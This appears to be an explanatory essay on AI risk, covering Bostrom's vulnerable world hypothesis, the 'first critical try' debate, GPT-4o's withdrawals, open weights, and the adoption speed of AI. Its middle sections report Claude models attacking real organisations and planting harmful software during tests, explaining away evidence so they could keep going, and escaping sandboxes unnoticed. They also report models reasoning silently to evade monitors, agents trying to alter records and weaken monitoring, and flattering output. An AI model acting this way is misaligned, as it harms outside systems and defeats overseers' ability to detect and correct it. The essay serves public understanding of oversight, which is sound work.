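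The Covid-19 pandemic partly supports Brown and Duguid's claim that society can organise against something that copies itself. Scientists produced vaccines in less than a year, but the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused almost 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Their argument about the environment is also weaker for an organism with few natural enemies, as people fear mirror bacteria would be.

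### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 Bostrom asked what would have happened if Joy's worry had already come true for nuclear weapons. Atom bombs are hard to make because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but physicists in the 1930s could not have been sure of this before they did the research. He imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He called this case "easy nukes" and thought civilisation would probably not have survived it in anything like its present form.

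If one adult in ten million wanted to destroy a city, a world of six billion adults would contain 600 such people. To have even a 50% chance of stopping all of them, the police would need about a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. Ordinary policing is far less effective than that because most police work starts after a crime.

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, and people have not yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably prevent individuals from acting, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have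 a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. He defined devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade.

Easy nukes is one of several dangers he described. In another, a state risks so little and gains so much by striking first that war becomes hard to avoid. He also gave the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere as an example of a danger that an experiment could have revealed too late.

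His possible remedies include steering research away from dangerous inventions and giving governments far greater powers to prevent crime. He imagined everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which computers would monitor for signs of forbidden work. He suggested that a black ball might require this system but did not propose introducing it now, and he admitted that a tyrant could abuse it.

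Critics regard that danger as decisive. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a worldwide totalitarian state could be a permanent catastrophe, because it would have no free neighbours to show its people another way to live. He also warned that fear of other disasters might help bring such a state about. A government with perfect surveillance would lower the risk from a few hundred murderous individuals but greatly increase the harm one bad ruler could do.

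The urn is also a doubtful model of invention, because one invention can change how dangerous another is. Vaccines make some germs less dangerous, and better locks make some tools less useful to burglars. Bostrom's thought experiment shows that a black ball is conceivable, but not that physics or biology allows one. The hypothesis is still a useful warning against assuming that the future will be as safe as the past. Uranium happened to be hard to enrich, but the next powerful weapon may not need an ingredient that is as hard to obtain.

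### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

People who worry about AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. In May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, OpenAI's leaders suggested that very powerful AI might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

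AI resembles nuclear weapons in that a few competing organisations can make decisions that affect people everywhere. Each may take risks because it fears that a rival will get there first, even if all would prefer to go more slowly. People in countries with no part in a decision could suffer from it, as they would in a nuclear winter. But Hiroshima showed what an atom bomb does, and no event has shown that AI can kill on that scale, so comparing the two can make the danger from AI seem better established than it is.

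The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI works less well for generality. A nuclear warhead is for deterrence and war, so a government can lock it away without affecting anybody's daily life. An AI model can help one chemist design a medicine and another design a poison, and a rule that removed the dangerous ability might also remove much of the useful one. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, which is why the IAEA exists, but they are concentrated in about 440 power reactors in some 30 countries. Inspectors can visit those reactors, but not every office, school and home where people use AI.

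The difference is larger because AI models can be copied. A country with one warhead must obtain more plutonium or uranium to make a second, while someone with an AI model can make another in the time it takes to copy a file. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. In 2023, the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers, appeared on a public website about a week after the model's release. Running a large model still takes powerful computers, so a stolen copy is less useful to a thief who can't afford them.

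The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons partly holds for materials that inspectors can see. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and they treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. Training the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses, so a government could look for the buildings and count the chips. Once trained, however, a model is a file that gives off no radiation and needs no factory. Inspectors who watch a company delete it cannot know whether somebody has kept a copy, whereas they can confirm that a missile is gone by watching workers cut it up.

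## Why is AI said to leave little room for correcting mistakes?

If a company cannot be sure it has deleted every copy of a faulty AI model, copies with the same faults may still exist. Some AI researchers worry that an AI system might itself stop people from correcting it, which would be a worse obstacle. They call this the problem of the "first critical try", meaning the first attempt at which failure would rule out another attempt.

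The argument is that advanced AI could take away the conditions that make trial and error safe:

1. People can correct a mistake only if they survive it, notice it and are able to reverse it.
2. A sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong aims could prevent correction by hiding what it was doing, resisting changes or killing the people who would make them.
3. Engineers can safely test only systems that lack this power, and those tests differ from the real case in ways that matter.
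4. Therefore, the first serious failure of such a system may also be the last.

An AI has the wrong aims here if it works towards results its makers did not intend. Researchers call preventing this "alignment". The argument shows that people may get no second chance if someone builds such a powerful system and its aims are wrong, but not that either condition will be met.

### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the argument most forcefully in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the future into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Engineers have to do their alignment work in the first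 period and rely on it in the second. Adler's review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that nobody would be left to learn from a failure, as Bostrom did for existential risks in general.

A reader's comment on Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reproduces the book's online supplement, which explains why earlier tests of an AI may mislead. Suppose people are considering making their co-worker Bob the dictator of their country, and first make him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because he is good, or because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. The trial cannot show which, because Bob never has the option of using an army against parliament.

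Suppose engineers think there is a 30% chance that a model has the wrong aims, and that a model with the right aims passes every test. If a model with the wrong aims has a 10% chance of failing each test, then 50 passes in a row lower the chance that the model has the wrong aims from 30% to about 0.2%. But if a model with the wrong aims behaves well whenever people could still stop it, it also passes all 50 tests, and the chance stays at 30%.

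Engineers could try to convince an AI in the laboratory that it had a real chance to take over, or examine its internal workings for signs of what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods rely on a theory of how the AI's mind works and how it will change as it becomes more capable. Nobody could fully check that theory until an AI had a real chance to take over.

A later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026), compares the problem to building space probes. In November 1982, engineers sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years. The update was meant to protect the battery, but it overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. NASA lost a later probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because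 fuel vapours had leaked and built up during eleven months in space. The engineers knew the relevant physics extremely well and had tested what they could on Earth.

Yudkowsky argues that people understand AI far less well than NASA understood its probes, so nobody should try to build a superintelligence with present methods. The Viking case is a good example of a correction that destroyed the means of making further corrections. But many probes have worked, and the overall record of successes and failures doesn't give the odds of success with AI.

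### Would smaller failures come first?

The main reply is that AI will improve gradually, so people will see smaller failures and learn from them. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, made an influential case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay on "takeoff speeds", meaning how fast AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a great deal. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even his slow takeoff would leave institutions little time by ordinary standards.

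In 2022 Christiano added that Yudkowsky often blurred the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thought they could learn a lot, and readers quoted him when they debated *Irretrievability* four years later. OpenAI took a similar position in a 2025 statement on safety. It had once expected human-level AI to arrive at a single moment, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, with people learning from each how to make the next one safe.

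Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, extended the story of Bob. He wrote that in reality there will be many Bobs. The first will do an intern's work, later ones will manage teams, and one might run a real town and then a province before any could run the world. People would get no warning only if every Bob hid his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak thought very unlikely. If each of ten generations of models had the wrong aims and a 30% chance of revealing them, the chance that none revealed them would be under 3%.

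That calculation assumes that the chances are independent and that the wrong aims are present from the start. But the aims might appear only in the last generation, or one method of hiding them might work for every generation. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable becomes dangerous after one 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak doubted that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after such a run. One commenter replied that methods often work on a small scale and then fail on a larger one.

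Other commenters objected that noticing failures isn't enough. Researchers who find a model scheming can change its training until they no longer detect any scheming, but they may only have removed the kind their monitors can catch. They could not test whether another kind remained until an AI was able to take over. Barak partly agreed. He thought people might explain away one failure after another, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

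Yudkowsky also says he never denied that people can learn from weaker systems. He questions whether they can learn enough. France studied the First World War carefully and built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, to prevent another invasion. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, and France fell in six weeks. The invasion was gradual in the sense that one battalion followed another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between them.

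In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake. Before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown the same kind of lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. This is encouraging, but an AI, unlike the Moon, might behave differently because it is being tested.

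The disagreement is therefore about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still be true of stronger ones. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that it gives no way to determine how much, which is fair, and the same is true of most replies to it. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's position, guessed that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. This is only one person's estimate, but it is a sensible kind of answer, because gradual progress can lower the risk substantially without removing it.

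### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon posted conversations in which it flattered them absurdly, praising terrible business plans and congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medicine. OpenAI blamed several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

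The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and a small group of users had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

This is good evidence for the gradual view. A fault reached a vast number of people, but they noticed it within days and the company reversed it. They noticed quickly because it appeared in ordinary conversations that anyone could photograph and share. A model that flattered only a few lonely people, or gave slightly worse advice on one subject, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

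Withdrawing the whole model was harder. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. It removed the model again in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. By then, families were suing OpenAI over suicides and other harm that they blamed on the model.

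The resistance to withdrawing GPT-4o came from people who valued it, and OpenAI, which wanted to keep them as customers, kept the model available for another six months. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to protect itself. The argument about critical tries is usually made about an AI that prevents correction by deception or force, but a system may also become hard to withdraw because enough people want to keep it. Here the obstacle was temporary because the company still controlled every copy.

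### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights so anyone can run the models on their own computers. Meta did this with Llama 2 in July 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did it with R1 in January 2025. A developer can publish a better version later but cannot make people install it or delete the old one.

A developer cannot keep a model's safeguards in place once it has released the model's weights. Simon Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had largely undone the safety training of Llama 2 models for less than $200 each. A licence can forbid this, but the developer cannot find everyone who does it.

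Withdrawing an AI model achieves little once other people have copied it. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained it on part of a huge collection of pictures from the web. In 2023, Stanford researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in that collection. The company Runway took down its public copy of the model in August 2024, but other people had copied it long before and it remained easy to find.

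Published weights also have safety advantages. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, and no single bad update can reach every copy. If GPT-4o's weights had been published, people who had come to rely on it could have kept using it without persuading OpenAI to keep it available. These advantages may well outweigh the loss of control for a model whose worst faults are tolerable. No published model has yet caused a catastrophe.

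Still, publishing an AI model can be irreversible even if the model has no wrong aims and can't resist correction. A developer can keep some ability to change course by waiting. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version and watching for misuse. It found little and published the largest version in November. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, so the caution may have been unnecessary, but it delayed the full release by only a few months, and OpenAI could have stopped at any stage before the last.

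### Four break-ins during tests

In 2026, several AI companies found that their models had entered real organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed one incident on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three more, and a longer Anthropic assessment published in September added a fourth.

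In each of Anthropic's cases, an outside partner had built an exercise in which one of the company's Claude models had to find secret information on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. One model attacked a real company with a similar name to the fictional one. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software into a public library that programmers use, and 15 outside systems installed it. The library removed it in less than an hour. Another model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but when researchers reran the episode from different points, it usually carried on.

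No alarm sounded in any of the four cases. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. That search missed the fourth, which happened in January and was discovered only in August, when staff were collecting records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic took longer to understand the incidents than to find them. In July, it said the incidents looked more like operational failures than bad behaviour, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still went ahead and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

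Anthropic has since tightened its test environments and the rules for outside partners. It also added monitors that halt a run if a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had its own incident in August after deliberately giving agents internet access. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered its test designs.

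These events largely fit Barak's prediction. People survived the failures, found them and made changes, and Anthropic called the incidents "valuable warning shots". Some newer models also behave better. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. In another test, Mythos 5 tried to leave its permitted environment in 59% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none.

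Not all new models show this improvement, however. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's new model attacked systems outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Anthropic could also have made Mythos 5 safer earlier. It had trained one version with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure instead of breaking rules, and another without them. It released the second because staff found it easier to use and safety tests showed only a small difference. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Commercial pressure and weak evidence can thus delay a correction that is already possible.

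The incidents also support the premise that tests differ from the real case. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these reruns. Anthropic therefore cannot tell whether the 30% figure predicts what the models would do to real targets. Nothing in its pre-release tests had pointed to failures this severe.

The incidents do not show an AI preventing correction. In each, one copy of a model was pursuing the task it had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide the evidence and no sign of other aims. Some of the models tried to stop the exercise.

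### Can people still see what a model is doing?

Barak's reply depends on people noticing failures as they grow. Developers increasingly use a second AI to monitor what a model does and often its "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts in *Loss of Oversight* to describe how such oversight might weaken. In a second AISI report that December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

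One of these properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the results, reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. A monitor cannot read a plan that a model never writes down. Newer models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

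AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs across all environments. If it refused equally often in the weakest one, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the runs there. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off and measured what the model could do when asked, not what it would do unprompted. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

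Letting the monitor read the reasoning doesn't always help. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, the same monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written that it was causing harm, and it missed the harmful actions. A developer could run one monitor that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't, but a model that reasoned silently and acted in small, ordinary-looking steps might get past both.

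Models also seem to respond to being watched. In one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. Some of its agents had also tried to alter records of their own work and weaken the monitoring of internal jobs. These attempts were clear from their written reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

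These results are the strongest evidence so far against relying on small failures as warnings. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere. If it can also reason without writing its reasoning down, investigators have less to examine after a failure. But none of the results show that a model has hidden aims. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

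### The claim that nobody can test directly

The hardest part of the argument to check is the claim that a future AI could stop everyone from correcting it, because no AI has yet had this power and a full test would require the catastrophe to happen. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

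Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, go further. They object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no evidence could refute the book's case. The objection is partly fair, because if a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win, good behaviour fits both the hopeful view and the fearful one. A claim can be true even if nobody can safely test it, but people who want others to give up a very useful technology need more than a claim that fits every observation.

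Parts of the argument are easier to check. One of Barak's critics suggested that a warning might come from an AI that had only a 10% chance of success but acted anyway because it expected more capable systems to replace it. That would show that a model could have the wrong aims and act on them, while leaving people able to respond. The absence of such an attempt would prove little, because an AI with the wrong aims might wait.

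Developers can also test whether lessons carry over from one generation of models to the next. Before training a larger model, a company could publish predictions of how often the model will deceive users, leave its permitted environment or evade a monitor, and then let outsiders measure the results. If the predictions were repeatedly wrong, as when Anthropic's tests failed to predict the behaviour of Mythos 5, the company would have a reason to stop while it could still correct its mistakes. Accurate predictions would make the gradual view more credible, but Yudkowsky could still reply that none of them concerned a system able to defeat humanity.

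## How fast and how widely do AI's effects spread in practice?

Laboratory tests measure what a model can do, but a model changes little until people get access to it, choose to use it and reorganize their work around it. These steps happen at different speeds, and much of the disagreement about how quickly AI is spreading comes from measuring different steps.

Capability is what the best models can do, access is who can use them, and adoption is who actually uses them and how much. Institutional change usually comes last, when hospitals, courts and companies alter their rules, jobs and procedures. The gap between capability and access has almost closed, because a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready.

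| Step | Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Mathematics problems a model can solve without written working | Those that take a strong student about 40 minutes (2026) | Whether anyone uses the ability |
| Adoption by individuals | People using ChatGPT each week | About 900 million (February 2026) | What they use it for, and for how long |
| Adoption by businesses | American firms that used AI in the past two weeks | About 18% (early 2026) | Whether one employee used it or all of them did |
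| Intensity of use | Share of American work hours in which people use generative AI | 5.7% (August 2025) | Whether the work got better |

The figure for users comes from OpenAI, and the figure for businesses comes from the US Census Bureau. The bureau's figure was about 10% in 2025, but part of the rise came from a change in the question, which now covers any business function, not only the production of goods and services. Other surveys give far higher numbers. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Many of them worked for large companies, whereas the Census Bureau samples from all firms with employees, most of which are tiny.

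The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that workers spent about two and a quarter hours of a 40-hour week using generative AI, averaged over users and non-users. More than half of American adults under 65 were using it at the time, so its reach was already wide while average use at work was still light.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case that the later steps determine how fast AI's effects spread is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay divides the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations,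 laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity as a normal technology too, so the label does not mean that AI is minor. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. Factory owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

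Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can kill or ruin people. Before a hospital relies on a prediction tool, someone has to show that it works there, and it may not. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked a tool that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

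Doctors also have to worry about malpractice suits, professional codes and the rules on medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) cites a survey in which about 12% of American doctors said in 2024 that they asked chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Even heavy use of AI need not replace people. In 2025 the magazine Prospect reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. The clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

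These barriers control what doctors do, but a patient at home can ask a chatbot about a drug without anyone's approval. GPT-4o, for example, congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medicine, though no hospital had adopted it for such conversations. Safety-critical uses can therefore spread quickly among the public even when institutions are slow to adopt them.

### Resilience, and who has to wait

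Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new tool without seeking approval. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), so their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI was normal. He concluded that its effect on jobs so far was normal but its risks were not.

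Thompson thought the risks justified extraordinary government action, but Kapoor and Narayanan prefer what Wildavsky called resilience. Their examples include paying people to report software flaws, helping schools and hospitals find their own weaknesses, and checking orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker used AI. They argue that restricting access to the best models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are just months behind.

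They admit that governments have neglected resilience, which takes money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They also accept that restrictions may help in the short run. A few months could matter a great deal to a power company repairing known flaws. Like trial and error, resilience works only for harms that people can survive, so it suits cyberattacks much better than the release of an organism such as a mirror bacterium.

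### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

Narayanan and Kapoor at first thought bias explained the common feeling that AI was arriving faster than earlier technologies. In their 2025 guide, they said they had been wrong. Someone who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to buy a computer first, and prices fell slowly enough for people to learn as they went. A new AI feature reaches everybody at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor still think people mostly decide not to. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. The two also said they should have recommended resilience for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

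A more important change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The guide said this would not lead to superintelligence, because a better design does not remove obstacles outside the machine, though a footnote granted that its thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference of AI researchers that the framework held "unless and until" something like self-improvement broke the pattern. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that would, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. They expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and called for "dramatic institutional change".

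The new condition is sensible, but it concedes part of what was in dispute. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts such a break within two to ten years. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. A technology could spread as gradually as electricity and still do things no earlier technology did.

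### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They start from the growth of human research effort, which is about 4% a year. They estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year, with larger training runs and better methods contributing a factor of ten and additional chips a factor of 2.5. That is an increase of 2,400% a year, about 600 times the rate for human research effort.

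Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work in a year and AI does one. The next year humans do 104 and AI does 25, and the year after that humans do 108 and AI does 625. AI adds little to the total at first but does most of the work two years later. The example assumes that AI can do every kind of thinking that research requires, which MacAskill and Moorhouse considered fairly likely within years.

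More research does not produce progress in proportion. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and they find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = a × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. The power of 0.75 means 100 times as much effort produces progress only about 32 times as fast. The negative power means progress slows as technology advances unless effort keeps rising.

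For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort must first rise 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40% a year to offset ideas getting harder to find. Over a decade, that multiplies effort by 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches the human total, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress at the present rate.

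Research needs more than thought. A drug trial takes years however clever its designers are, and a laboratory has only so many instruments. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this objection by arguing that AI could plan far better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that the rate of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged. Overall progress could then be fast, but patients waiting for a cure would not notice gains that were mostly in mathematics.

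A more serious problem appears in a footnote where MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a different formula, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. In this formula, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do and have to wait for experiments. Multiplying research effort by ten million then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear under this formula. The exponents in their preferred formula come from the twentieth century, when research effort grew about 20-fold, and nobody has data on the effects of a ten-million-fold increase.

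*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers about an intelligence explosion and found them divided. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that explosive progress would follow within two years of AI outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would follow within thirty years.

### Slow institutions as a brake or a danger

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions change slowly, but they draw the opposite lesson. They argue that people will make worse decisions if technology speeds up and human thinking does not. They imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, leaving people a tenth of the time to make the same decisions.

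Slow institutions delay a technology's harms only if it needs their cooperation before it can affect anyone. A new drug needs regulators' approval, so slow regulators delay its harms along with its benefits. A new weapon or a method of breaking into computers may not need any institution's cooperation, in which case a slow institution delays only the defence against it.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, such as writing code that must pass a test. MacAskill and Moorhouse had expected mathematics and computer science to speed up first. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had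 out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests, but the prediction now looks weaker.

However, US economic growth was about average when Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson. Unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, AI agents also did badly at open-ended research, where answers can't be marked automatically. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. The team plans to repeat this first round of tests with newer models.

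The economic figures are weaker evidence than they look. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect explosive progress only after AI matches human researchers, so ordinary growth before then is consistent with both their view and Narayanan and Kapoor's. A better test would be whether growth speeds up once AI can do good open-ended research. If the economy still grew at its usual rate for years afterwards, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the bottlenecks.

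### arXiv's doubled workload

The website arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them and volunteer moderators check submissions, is an example of individuals adopting AI faster than an institution can adjust. The number of papers it received in a month took about eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's own announcement, reports that the number then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Those papers generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Annual growth had risen from about 10% to about 40%.

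From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv worked out new rules and better tools. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions still rose, to about 42,000 in October. If the recent trend had continued, October would have brought about 41,500.

One month is too short to judge the policy, and October may be a busier month than September. But the cap could never have done much to limit the total, because 21,000 people submitting two papers each would produce 42,000. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. A scientist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit.

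AI reduced the work of writing papers more than the work of checking them. No boss or regulator had to approve the change, so the usual obstacles to adoption did little to slow it. Boboris says only that AI is helping to drive the increase, and nobody has measured how much of it is due to AI. Doubling the number of papers also doesn't necessarily double knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that in highly competitive fields such as science and law, AI may help everyone produce more without making society much better off.

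### Wide reach with a small effect

A chatbot company could change what its product says to millions of people by editing one set of instructions. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball. People noticed at once, but a subtler effort might escape attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much such an effort would achieve.

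Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they divided the participants at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

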